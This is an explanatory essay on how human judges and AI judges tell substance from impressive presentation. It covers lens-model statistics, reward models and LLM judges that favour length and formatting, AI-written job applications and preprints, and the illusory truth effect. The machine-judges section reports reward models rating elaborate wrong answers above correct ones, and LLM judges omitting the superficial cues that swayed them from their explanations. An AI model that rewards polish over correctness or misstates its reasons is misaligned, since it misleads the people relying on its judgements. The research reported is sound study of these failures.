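# Telling substance from impressive presentation: how human and machine judges do it and where they fail

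## Substance, presentation and the judge's problem

People often have to judge work that they can't fully check. A town councillor who is an accountant, for example, might have an hour to choose between two consultants' reports on flood defences. One report runs to sixty pages, with coloured maps, a chapter of equations and a well-known firm's name on the cover, and it recommends a new embankment. The other is twelve plain pages from two engineers she has never heard of, and it recommends widening a culvert. She has time to read both and check the sums in a table or two, but she can't rerun either flood model and doesn't know the literature.

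Psychologists have run experiments on judgements like hers since the 1950s. Language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it) now do some grading because human grading is slow and expensive, so machine-learning researchers have more recently run similar experiments on them. Both groups want to know how much a verdict depends on the work itself and how much on its presentation.

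*Substance* means the properties of a piece of work that the judge wants to know about, such as whether its claims are true or it does its job. *Presentation* means everything about the work that can change while the substance stays the same, including its wording, length, layout, tone and the name on the cover.

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a research idea as a pair, substance S and presentation T. A pure change of style replaces T and leaves S alone, but in practice rewriting an idea's style sometimes changes its substance too. The researchers had a language model rewrite ideas from 600 conference papers in various styles, and human annotators compared samples of the rewrites with the originals. Simple paraphrases kept the scientific substance in 97.5% of 40 pairs. The most heavily promotional rewrites, which combined a grand vision with claims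 of novelty and practical value, kept it in 87.5%. Roughly one in eight of those had therefore changed the idea itself, although the instructions were to change only how it sounded.

Clarity is also hard to classify as substance or presentation. A clear report is faster to read, and its reader has a better chance of noticing a mistake. When Ji and colleagues had language models score the rewritten ideas, the clarity scores varied most with style, by 1.185 points on average, and it's hard to call that an error. Feasibility scores came next, at 0.702 points, which is harder to excuse because describing a research plan more grandly doesn't make it easier to carry out. With a poem, the distinction between substance and presentation nearly disappears, because the wording is a large part of what the reader came for. Whether prose counts as substance therefore depends on what the judge wants to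 know. It is presentation for the councillor, who wants the right flood forecast, but an editor about to print the same report for residents would count much of it as substance.

### The lens model

The councillor can't see whether a forecast is accurate, only features that may go with accuracy. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who took the idea from his colleague Fritz Heider, compared this to looking through a lens. *Brunswik’s Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes the modern version. The target, which the judge has to infer, is on the far side of the lens, and her verdict is on the near side. The *cues* between them are the features she can observe, such as the maps, the page count, the firm's name, or whether the columns of a table add up.

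A cue's *validity* is how strongly it is associated with the target in a given environment, and its *weight* is how strongly it influences a particular judge's verdict. The two can differ greatly. Arithmetic that adds up may be a fairly valid cue to careful engineering, but a reader who never checks it gives it almost no weight. The coloured maps may get a lot of weight despite having little validity. Cues also tend to occur together (a large firm can afford both the maps and the extra pages), so a judge who counts each one separately may be counting the same fact twice.

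Researchers estimate all this from many verdicts on cases where they know the answer. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 1955 study in which ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of each patient's responses to an inkblot test. The patients' scores on a standard IQ test served as the correct answers. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the test scores was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

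That correlation is what the lens model calls accuracy, and in its simplified form it is the product of three quantities:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs

- **Re** is the predictability of the environment: the highest correlation with the truth that any fixed weighting of the available cues could reach.
- **Rs** is the consistency of the judge: how closely her verdicts follow a fixed weighting of her own. A judge who gives the same report a 7 in the morning and a 5 after lunch has a low Rs.
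- **G** is the match between her weights and the right ones. It is the correlation between the verdicts that her weighting would produce and those that the best weighting would produce.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the full equation, which adds the term C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²). C captures whatever the weighted sums miss, for example a cue that the judge used but the researchers left out. C averaged only 0.05 in the studies they collected, so the short form is good enough for most purposes.

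Suppose the councillor is a good judge, with G = 0.9 and Rs = 0.9. If Re is 0.6, her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.49. Now let Re fall to 0.2, say because cheap software lets anyone produce the maps and equations that once required a competent firm. Her accuracy drops by two thirds, to 0.16, even though she reads the same way as before. Trying harder would help little, since even a flawless judge, with G and Rs both at 1, would reach only 0.2 in that environment. To do better she needs different cues, which she could get by, for example, recomputing a table from its raw figures.

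Holding G fixed in the example is generous, because in practice G would probably fall along with Re. If maps lose their validity while correct arithmetic stays valid, the right weights change, and a judge who keeps using her old weights no longer matches them.

The evidence that a judge's skill is separate from her environment is mixed. Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 task environments from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. Accuracy averaged 0.55, with G at 0.81, Re at 0.79 and Rs at 0.80. Across the whole set, Re had almost no correlation with either G (−0.01) or Rs (0.08), so people weighed cues about as well, and as consistently, in noisy environments as in predictable ones. In the field studies, however, Re and Rs correlated at 0.52, which suggests that outside the laboratory a less predictable environment may also make judges less consistent. All these results compare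 different judges in different places, and none tracks a single judge as her cues become less reliable. The averages are also rough, since *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* faults earlier pooled analyses for failing to correct properly for measurement error.

### Crossing content with presentation

A judge's track record on ordinary work is weak evidence of which cues she uses. Good work often looks good, so someone who picks the better-looking report without reading either may still be right most of the time. To separate substance from presentation, experimenters create four pieces of work by giving sound content and weak content each a plain and an impressive presentation. Most of the later experiments use some form of this crossed test.

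Here are invented scores out of ten from one judge:

| | Weak content | Sound content |
|---|---|---|
| Plain presentation | 4 | 5 |
| Impressive presentation | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Each column is a *content-matched pair*, two versions with the same substance but different presentation. In both columns, the judge rates the impressive version 1.5 points higher. Each row shows her *discernment*, the difference between her ratings of sound and weak work, which is 1 point in both rows. So she does respond to substance, and impressive presentation doesn't reduce that response.

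She still picks the weak report whenever presentation conflicts with substance, because she gives a plain sound report 5 and an impressive weak one 5.5. She chooses correctly when both reports are plain, when both are impressive, and when only the sound one is impressive. An observer who averaged over these four cases would report 75% accuracy and miss that she is always wrong in the conflict case. The harm depends on the mix of work that reaches her. If sound reports are nearly always the impressive ones, she will look like an excellent judge, but if half of her choices are conflicts, she will be right half the time, no better than chance.

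A judge can also be unaffected by presentation because it can't tell good work from bad. For example, a judge who gives every report a 5 shows no presentation effect. Ji and colleagues found this problem in one of the models they tested, OpenReviewer, which had extra training for reviewing scientific papers. In one of their settings, its scores hardly changed with style, but it never scored the stronger idea above the weaker one.

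### Machine judges

An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to score or compare pieces of work. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), the prompt contains a question, two answers marked off by labels, and a request to assess them for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The model writes its verdict in reply. Wu and Aji had GPT-4, a leading model of that year, compare answers whose length and errors they controlled, then converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players from wins and losses. Answers of about 100 words with several small factual errors were rated 1206, and correct answers of about 50 words were rated 1096. Under the Elo formula, that gap means the flawed long answer should win about 65% of direct comparisons. GPT-4 was partly following instructions, since the prompt asked it to consider detail. Crowd workers also favored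 the flawed long answers (1032 against 970), while experts, who judged a much smaller sample, rated the two almost equally (1024 against 1029).

The lens model also applies to such judges, but a judge that can identify a cue may still give it no weight. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 language models pairs of conflicting reports from sources with better and worse track records. In separate requests, they asked which source had the better record and which report to accept, and then they swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B named the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap did not change its choices. GPT-6 Sol named the better source every time and reversed its choice every time. Similarly, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that simple classifiers reading a model's internal states could tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones,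 even though the model's own answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round. An LLM judge's explanations don't reliably show which cues affected its verdict either. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges often change a verdict in response to a superficial cue and leave that cue out of the explanation. The dependable way to find a cue's weight is to change the cue and see whether the verdict changes.

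Ji and colleagues did this with the crossed test, which compares strong ideas in plain wording with weak ideas in impressive wording. On average, four general-purpose models chose the strong idea in 55.4% of these comparisons, but the models varied widely. When they had no background literature to consult, Qwen3.5-4B chose the strong idea 94% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 1% of the time. Ties count as failures in this measure, so 50% isn't exactly chance level, and none of the four was among the strongest models of 2026. Still, the claim that LLM judges fall for style is too coarse for results like these, which depend heavily on the judge.

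A *reward model* is a narrower kind of judge that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. It is trained on pairs of answers in which a rater has marked one as better, until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong with three short answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48. It gave 4.47 to an answer that wrongly said "entanglement", and 4.66 to the same wrong answer with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The benchmark is a crossed test with three levels of presentation: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and bullet points. On the "hard" comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, leading reward models of 2024 averaged 46.6% accuracy,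 slightly worse than guessing.

That figure is old, but the problem persists. *SteerRM* (2026) took six reward models and suppressed the internal features that track formatting. Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose by 3.4 to 10.3 points. It fell by an average of 5.1 points on the easy ones, where the right answer also looks better, so some of the models' earlier success there had come from formatting.

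Reward models are mostly used for *preference training*. As Laubrock summarises the usual sequence, a language model first learns from a vast body of text, then learns to imitate example dialogues, before developers optimise it for human or AI preferences. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers train a reward model on their choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. In both cases the data include only the rater's choice, not the reason for it, so a rater who picked an answer because it was longer supplies the same training example as one who picked it after checking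 the facts.

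## Why good presentation stops indicating good content

The councillor's accuracy fell by two thirds in the example above because maps and equations had become easy to produce. This can happen whenever impressive presentation becomes easier for people whose work is weak. Presentation can also mislead someone who picks the best-looking item from a large pool, even if it has become no easier to produce and nobody is faking anything.

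### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an observable feature can reveal a hidden quality if the feature is harder to acquire for people who lack that quality. His example was education, but the argument applies equally well to job applications.

Suppose an employer can't observe ability, and being hired is worth 10 units of effort to any applicant. An able applicant spends 4 units writing a letter tailored to the job. A weak applicant spends 12, because he has to work out what the job involves before he can write about it. If the employer hires only people who send tailored letters, an able applicant gains 10 − 4 = 6 by writing one, while a weak applicant would lose 2. So only able applicants write one, and the employer can trust the letter as a sign of ability even if she never checks its claims. The letter is a *costly signal*, a cue that is informative because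 people who lack the quality it indicates find it harder to produce.

Now suppose a program writes the letter, and sending a tailored one costs either applicant 1. Both gain 9 by sending one, so everyone does. An employer who still hires based on the letter is choosing at random, even though the letters may be better than before.

The signal works only while the job's value lies between what the letter costs able applicants and what it costs weak ones. If those costs were 4 and 6, the letter would be useless for a job worth 10, because both groups would send it, even though it would still cost weak applicants 50% more. The signal can also fail without any new technology. If the job's value rises to 15, weak applicants will send the letter even at a cost of 12, so a cue that works when little is at stake may stop working when a lot is.

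The employer could respond by asking for longer letters. Suppose the job is worth 10 units of effort, and each page takes able applicants 4 units and weak applicants 12. To deter weak applicants, she must ask for at least 10/12 of a page, which takes an able applicant about 3.3 units. If software then cuts the effort per page to 1 and 2 units, she must ask for at least five pages, which takes an able applicant 5 units. Able applicants now need more effort to prove themselves, even though writing has become easier for everyone. The effort they need is 10 × (able effort per page ÷ weak effort per page), so for a given job it depends only on that ratio. As the ratio approaches 1, the effort needed approaches the full value of the job, and once both groups need the same effort per page, no length of letter will separate them.

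*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) develops this more fully for a market in which companies sell writing help and employers can't see who bought it. In some cases able applicants can still prove themselves, but the extra work can outweigh what the software saves. In others, proving themselves would take too much work, so able and weak applicants send the same thing. The analysis is purely theoretical and assumes that employers draw correct conclusions from what they see. Real employers are also unlikely to read five pages from every applicant, which limits how much able applicants can do to stand out.

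### Job applications on Freelancer.com

Some of the best field evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a brief written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through that period, in November 2022. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some paying members a button that writes the proposal for them, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

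To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model read each proposal beside its job post and answer nine questions, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had read the details of the post and understood the goal of the task. The other four covered things a freelancer could reuse in any application, such as clear English, a professional tone and evidence of relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and near-copies of the freelancer's other proposals got zero on them. After rescaling, the total ran from 0 to 18. The study therefore depends on an LLM judge, but on a small sample the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

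The researchers then used employers' actual choices to estimate how large a discount would make up for a less tailored proposal. Before ChatGPT, when bids averaged about $149, one standard deviation of tailoring was worth $25.67. In data from after late March 2024, it was worth $14.85. Galdin and Silbert write in their abstract that employers' high willingness to pay was gone after LLMs arrived, which overstates a fall of 42%. But tailoring scores had also become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points than before, and the estimated effect of each point on employers' choices fell by almost two thirds.

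Employers seem to have valued the effort behind a proposal more than its polish. Before LLMs, they paid for the tailoring items but showed no detectable willingness to pay for the reusable ones. When the same freelancer spent longer on a proposal, it tended to score higher. The average time between opening a job post and applying was only 1.47 minutes, so a freelancer could stand out by reading the post for another minute. With the site's writing button, proposals that took longer scored lower instead, but the button's proposals still averaged 11.88 points, against 5.16 for proposals from before ChatGPT.

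These hiring choices show only how much weight employers gave the cue. To measure its validity, Galdin and Silbert checked whether the hired freelancer finished the job with a five-star rating. Before ChatGPT, each extra point of tailoring was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of a five-star job, but in the later data the association was roughly zero. Time spent on the application still predicted a five-star job almost as well as before, but employers could no longer infer that time from the text. Ratings exist only for freelancers who got the job, and the later sample had just 1,659 of them, so this result is less secure than the one about hiring choices.

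Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to estimate how hiring changes when written proposals stop indicating ability. They built a model of the market in which abler freelancers find it easier to put effort into a proposal, and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. They then removed the written signal and left everything else unchanged. In the simulated market, employers hire the top fifth of freelancers by ability 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often. Reputation, country and other visible features can't replace the written signal, because they account for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers then choose more on price, which hurts able freelancers because their costs tend to be higher. Employers as a group lose almost nothing, since wages fall by about 5%.

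The model infers these freelancers' ability from their bids and the time they spent applying, not from a test, so the percentages depend on the model being right about how ability, bids and application time are related. The simulation also assumes that letters carry no information, but employers in 2024 were still paying something for tailored ones.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the writing button itself, using 5.8 million applications from eight months of 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by how many important keywords a letter shared with the job post. Because only some membership plans included the button, they could compare freelancers who had it with those who didn't, before and after its launch. Using the button raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations, and freelancers whose earlier letters had been generic benefited most from access.

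Cui, Dias and Ye found that the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer opening a private chat with an applicant) weakened by 52% after the launch. Only 16.8% of applications used the button. The link weakened by 70% for those applications and by 36% for the rest, so freelancers who wrote their own letters probably got less credit for doing so. Some of the other applicants may have used ChatGPT instead, which the site's records don't show.

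Employers also gave 22% more weight to a freelancer's reputation score when choosing whom to contact. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs led to a hire, how many freelancers finished, or what they earned, which may mean that work histories made up for much of the information the letters no longer gave. But newcomers have no work history, and neither do most people applying for a first job or a university place.

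A rival explanation is that employers now care less about ability because AI does more of the work. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes a working paper in which employers choose freelancers more on price and less on experience where AI can do much of the work. If this were the main cause on Freelancer.com, employers should also value reputation less. Instead, Galdin and Silbert's estimate of what employers would pay for a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation rose from $27.96 to $46.24. Lower trust in the letters fits that rise better, although both changes could be happening at once.

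Better cover letters don't always help applicants, even before employers realize that applicants are using LLMs. *Labor market signals* (2026), which reports two field experiments with cover letters, also found that LLMs helped weaker applicants most. Yet these applicants got no more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using LLMs, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

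### Scientific papers

Something similar may have happened to scientific prose. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three large repositories, covering January 2018 to June 2024. To detect LLM use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites, and looked for the rewrites' word pattern in newer abstracts.

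They measured writing complexity with a standard readability formula, reversed so that longer sentences and longer words score higher. They then tested whether complexity was associated with publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, using about 264,000 papers from 2023 onwards. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if no LLM use was detected, but less likely if it was. Promotional language showed the same reversal.

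Publication is a rough measure of quality, and a paper posted in spring 2024 had only weeks to get published before the data ended. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore controlled for the month of posting. They also repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores instead of publication, and found the same reversal.

They conclude that complex LLM-written language often disguises weak science. The data fit that conclusion, but also fit others. Authors chose whether to use an LLM, so those who did may have differed in ways the study couldn't measure. The detector was run only on abstracts, and it probably missed authors who heavily rewrote the machine's text. Reviewers' scores and publication decisions also come from people who see the prose. If reviewers in 2024 had learned to recognise LLM-sounding writing and disliked it, some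 of the reversal would reflect that dislike rather than the science.

Light editing might also explain part of it. An author who edits a machine draft carefully may well end up with shorter, simpler sentences, in which case the most complex LLM-assisted papers would be the ones edited least. Nobody has tested this for the preprints, but the job applications show a similar pattern. With the writing button, freelancers who took longer had less tailored proposals by Galdin and Silbert's measure, while Cui and colleagues found that those who spent more time editing got more offers. All the papers predate the spread of reasoning models, so the effect may be much larger or smaller now.

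### Picking the best-looking item

Presentation can also mislead a judge who chooses the best of many. Suppose her impression of each item is

score = S + P

where S is its substance and P is what its presentation adds. Across the pool, both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero, and they are independent, so well-presented items are no better or worse than others on average. Measure S in units of its own standard deviation, which gives it a variance of 1, and call the variance of P *v*.

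Because S and P are independent and normal, an item's known score splits between substance and presentation, on average, in proportion to their variances. The expected substance is therefore the score divided by 1 + v. With equal variances, a high score is on average half substance and half presentation.

The highest score comes next. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average. The score has a variance of 1 + v and so a standard deviation of √(1 + v), which means that the top score averages 3.24 × √(1 + v). Dividing by 1 + v gives

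expected substance of the winner = 3.24 ÷ √(1 + v)

| Variance of presentation (v) | Average top score | Winner's average substance | Approximate rank of that substance among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1st |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11th |
| 4 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 74th |

When substance and presentation have equal variance, the best-looking item has 2.3 standard deviations of substance, against 3.2 for the truly best one. It is still very good, but only half as good as it looks. When presentation has four times the variance of substance, the winner's substance falls to 1.4, and about seventy items in the pool are probably better. The winner is overrated even though nobody in this example exaggerated anything, because the judge picked the highest score, and high-scoring items tend to have both good substance and flattering presentation. Developers who train a language model to score well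 with a judge apply the same kind of selection to far more candidates.

A judge has some control over v, because it depends on how much weight she gives presentation as well as on how much presentation varies. If she halves that weight, the variance presentation adds to her scores falls by a factor of four. This moves her from the bottom row of the table to the middle one and raises the winner's substance from 1.4 to 2.3.

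Selection can also make good presentation a sign of weaker substance. Suppose substance and presentation are uncorrelated and have equal variances across a pool of items, and a panel shortlists the top tenth by a score that combines the two. Within the shortlist, their correlation is about −0.7, because an item with weak presentation usually needed strong substance to get in. If a panel had shortlisted the councillor's two flood reports this way, the plain one would probably have better substance, even if plain reports are no better in general.

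The calculation so far has assumed that presentation and substance are unrelated, which tends to become true as a costly signal weakens. If their correlation is instead 0.5, the winner in the worst row of the table has substance about 2.5 standard deviations above average, even though presentation still has four times the variance of substance. If easy imitation then reduces the correlation to zero, the figure drops to 1.4. Presentation used to help the judge but is now noise, which lowers the winner's substance more when the pool is large.

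A larger pool of applicants doesn't necessarily help an employer. Applications per job in Galdin and Silbert's sample rose from about 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. If substance and presentation had equal variances, that increase would raise the expected substance of the top-scoring applicant from 1.4 to 1.7. But if the variance of presentation also quadrupled, the expected substance would fall to about 1.0, so the employer would do worse with twice as many applicants. These variances are invented, and the comparison assumes that the extra applicants are as able as the original ones, though they may be less able.

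### Environments in which judges can't relearn

If a cue becomes misleading, a judge can correct for it once she finds out. A weather forecaster who relies on a misleading sign finds out the next morning. A complex environment, as the term is used here, is one where a judge can't quickly find out how valid her cues currently are.

One cause is that judges have more to read. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin describes employers receiving around 60 applications within a few minutes. She and Silbert estimate that the number an employer seriously considered rose from about 12 to 17 per job, far less than the number arriving. Scientists have more to read too. Kusumegi and colleagues estimate that authors who started using LLMs then posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the repository, than similar authors who didn't. Editors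 and employers who have more to read in the same hours have less time to check each item, so they rely more on what they can see at a glance.

Specialisation makes checking harder even when there is time for it. Someone who hires a programmer because she can't program also can't judge the code in the proposal, since that takes the skill she is trying to buy. She could ask another programmer, but then she has to decide whether that person is any good.

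Feedback is often late or missing. Most employers on Freelancer.com hire for one-off projects, as Cui and colleagues point out, so few see enough results to learn which letters to trust. They also see results only for the person they chose. An employer who rejects a plain proposal from an excellent programmer never finds out what she missed, and may go on rejecting plain proposals for years. The councillor gets even less feedback, since a serious flood might not come for decades, and when it does it will test only the scheme she picked.

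The freelance market adjusted faster than this might suggest. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened in the first month after the button appeared. Employers who had hired on the site before cut their reliance on tailoring by about half, and employers with no previous hire in the data cut theirs by just over a quarter. The second group had seen few or no earlier letters, but Cui and colleagues suggest that they may have heard about AI writing in the news or noticed that an unusual number of their letters were polished. Judges can therefore discount a cue because they know how people now produce it, without waiting for results. This is easier with cover letters, where the change was sudden and widely known, than with a cue that loses its validity over twenty years.

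### Why presentation often stays informative

Many cues remain informative, though less so, after they become easy to imitate. Employers in 2024 still preferred tailored proposals, as the $14.85 figure shows, and among papers without detected LLM use, complex writing was still associated with publication. Effort can also shift from writing to editing. Freelancers sent over 75% of their AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button that generated them. But among those who used the button, spending about three minutes longer than usual on a letter was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, when the average chance was 0.44%. They may have spent longer on jobs that suited them anyway, so the editing may not have caused the difference.

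Imitation is also a problem only when writers have a reason to imitate. Galdin and Silbert distinguish writing to persuade from writing to inform. A freelancer competing with sixty others wants to look ideal for every job, so she will use any tool that helps. An engineer who writes up a fault for the colleague who has to fix it gains nothing by making a vague diagnosis sound precise. Tools that make writing easier should make her notes clearer, and that clarity can remain a fair sign that she understands the fault. When jobs are plentiful, even freelancers might use an LLM to explain which kinds of work they want, which would help employers find a good match.

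Easily produced polish can even remove a misleading cue, because some differences in presentation, such as those due to whether a scientist grew up speaking English, never had much to do with substance. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, biologists with Asian names at institutions in Asia had the largest rise in output after taking up LLMs, at 89%. If a tool lets these scientists write as fluently as anyone else, v in the selection formula falls, and the best-looking paper is more likely to be one of the best.

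This helps only if the judge can see some of the substance. A journal editor with the data and methods may judge better once every paper reads equally well, but an employer with only the letter would be choosing at random. Proposals on Freelancer.com were also still far from equally well tailored by 2024. The standard deviation of tailoring scores had risen from about 3 points to 4.6, probably because some freelancers were using the new tools heavily while others were still writing or recycling their own proposals.

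## Ease of reading and repetition as cues to truth

Writing software makes almost any text easier to read, and people tend to believe a claim slightly more when they can take it in easily. Psychologists use the term *processing fluency* for how easily a person perceives, reads or understands something. Some of this ease comes from the text, such as from short sentences or dark ink on white paper. The rest comes from the reader, who finds a sentence easier today if she read it last week, even if she has forgotten reading it.

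The usual account of how ease leads to belief has four steps. A reader takes in a claim easily, and she feels that ease, usually without putting a name to it. She then takes it as a sign that the claim fits what she knows, when it actually came from the typeface or from having seen the claim before. As a result, the claim seems truer, or she feels that she understands it better than she does.

Mistaking where a feeling of ease comes from is understandable. People judge whether a claim is true in several ways, such as by asking whether it fits what they know, whether it is coherent, and whether its source is credible. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) argue that ease is informative for all of these, so it is a usable shortcut. They add that ease can override knowledge when a claim feels true and no alternative comes easily to mind.

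### The illusory truth experiment

Repetition is the best-studied way to make a claim easier to process without changing it. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes the first experiment, by Hasher and colleagues in 1977. People rated the truth of plausible statements in three sessions. Some statements were true, such as that lithium is the lightest metal, and some were false, such as that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). In the second and third sessions, half of the statements were repeated from earlier sessions. Truth ratings for the repeated statements rose from session to session, as much for false statements as for true ones. This increase in perceived truth with repetition is called the *illusory truth effect*.

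Most later experiments have two phases. People first see a list of statements and do something unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. Hassan and Barber showed 51 people trivia statements and asked them a week later to rate the truth of old and new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. Repeated statements averaged 4.49 and new ones 3.76. Some statements appeared up to nine times, and up to 27 times in a second experiment. Belief rose with each repetition but by less each time, with the largest increase when people saw a statement for the second time. A consultant who repeats a doubtful forecast in the summary, the conclusions and the press release therefore gains the most from the first repetition.

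The best estimate of the effect's size comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeated statements received truth ratings 0.37 standard deviations higher than new ones (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen repeated statement would be rated higher than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time. The estimate is corrected for small-study effects, which can arise because small studies are more likely to be published when they find large effects. Without the correction, estimates ranged from 0.46 to 0.75, depending on the formula and the method of filling in missing statistics.

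Results varied widely between studies. Ye and colleagues trace part of the variation to the kind of statement, the task people did when they first saw it, how long they saw it, and whether anything indicated that it was true or false. The effect of repetition was 0.43 when there was no such indication. It reversed to −0.90 when people learned after the first phase that a statement was false, meaning they rated these statements as much less true than new ones. It was −0.21 when they knew that a particular source always gave false statements. Labelling a statement "false" did less; the effect was 0.27, not reliably different from the effect without a label. Some of these figures rest on only five or seven effect sizes, so the ranking of the methods could easily change.

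A warning seems to reduce the effect only if people get it before they first read the statements, according to experiments cited in a reviewer's comment published with the meta-analysis. A warning just before the truth ratings made no difference, perhaps because asking people to rate truth already warns them that some statements are false. Paying for accuracy doesn't seem to help either. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes experiments in which the psychologist Nadia Brashier and her colleagues offered participants a $1 bonus, which changed nothing even when the researchers kept reminding people about it.

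### Judging accuracy at first sight

The most promising remedy is to have people judge whether a claim is true when they first meet it. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, found that this removed the later illusory truth effect, but only when people had prior knowledge of the subject, according to Nieman Lab. For example, The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that rating the obscure false claim that Garfield was the twenty-first US president gave participants no protection.

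*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that doesn't fit this condition. The statements described products from invented brands, so nobody could have known whether they were true. In the first experiment, 527 people only read 60 statements at first, then rated those and 60 new ones, and they rated the repeated statements as truer. In the second experiment, people judged the truth of each statement on first reading, and afterwards rated repeated and new statements as equally true.

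But in the 1977 experiment, participants judged the truth of obscure facts in every session, and the effect still appeared. Bell and colleagues, by contrast, told people at the start that some of the statements were advertising, which may have made them more suspicious. Their participants also did only about a minute of arithmetic between the two phases, so they may have remembered their first ratings. Nobody has settled which of these differences matters. Calvillo and Smelter (2020) found in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* that judging accuracy early also reduces the effect for news headlines, so the benefit isn't limited to trivia. The safest conclusion is that the councillor should question a forecast the first time she sees it, and that this will help most where she knows something about floods.

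### Whether knowledge protects against repetition

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a false statement made it more believable even to people who knew better. Psychologists had assumed that repetition had this effect only on claims people knew nothing about. To explain the result, Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people judge statements.

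In the knowledge-first model, a reader judging a statement searches her memory first, and ease of reading influences her only if she finds no answer. In the fluency-first model, ease sometimes leads her straight to "true", and she searches her memory only when it doesn't. Suppose that she can retrieve the right answer 80% of the time, that she guesses "true" half the time when she has nothing to go on, and that repetition raises the chance that ease leads her to answer "true", when it comes into play, from 10% to 30%. Repeating a false statement then raises her acceptance of it from 11% to 13% under the knowledge-first model, and from 19% to 37% under the fluency-first model.

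Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better. Ten years later, Shechter and Klauer disputed this in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), objecting to how the earlier work had set up the rival model. Several combinations of its settings predicted exactly the same data, so nobody could estimate the settings separately. It also assumed that people recall what they know equally well whether a statement is true or false, although a true statement is a better reminder of the relevant fact. After repairing the rival model, they reanalysed seven existing data sets and found that neither model fitted clearly better.

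They then ran an experiment that included obviously absurd statements, for which the two models' predictions should differ most. Repetition raised acceptance of true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, of plausible false ones by 0.25 and of absurd ones by 0.17. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the fluency-first model fitted them badly. In a second experiment, people saw a hint before each statement. Before reading that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, for example, they might learn that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. The hints made people far more accurate but didn't shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the fluency-first model, but this time both fitted poorly.

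So the reanalysis undermines the evidence for the fluency-first model, but it doesn't show that knowledge fully protects anyone, because repetition made even the absurd statements seem slightly truer. Fazio (2020), in *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, had also addressed one weakness of the original study by measuring what people knew before showing them anything.

The dispute matters because the two models predict different effects on discernment. If repetition mostly changes people's guesses about things they don't know, sound and unsound claims gain credibility equally and discernment hardly changes. If it stops people from using what they know, discernment falls. *Multinomial Models of the Repetition-Based Truth Effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2024) reports three experiments on this question. The results favoured a loss of discernment, but they couldn't rule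 out a simple shift towards answering "true" if people's knowledge differs between true and false statements.

### When ease is good evidence

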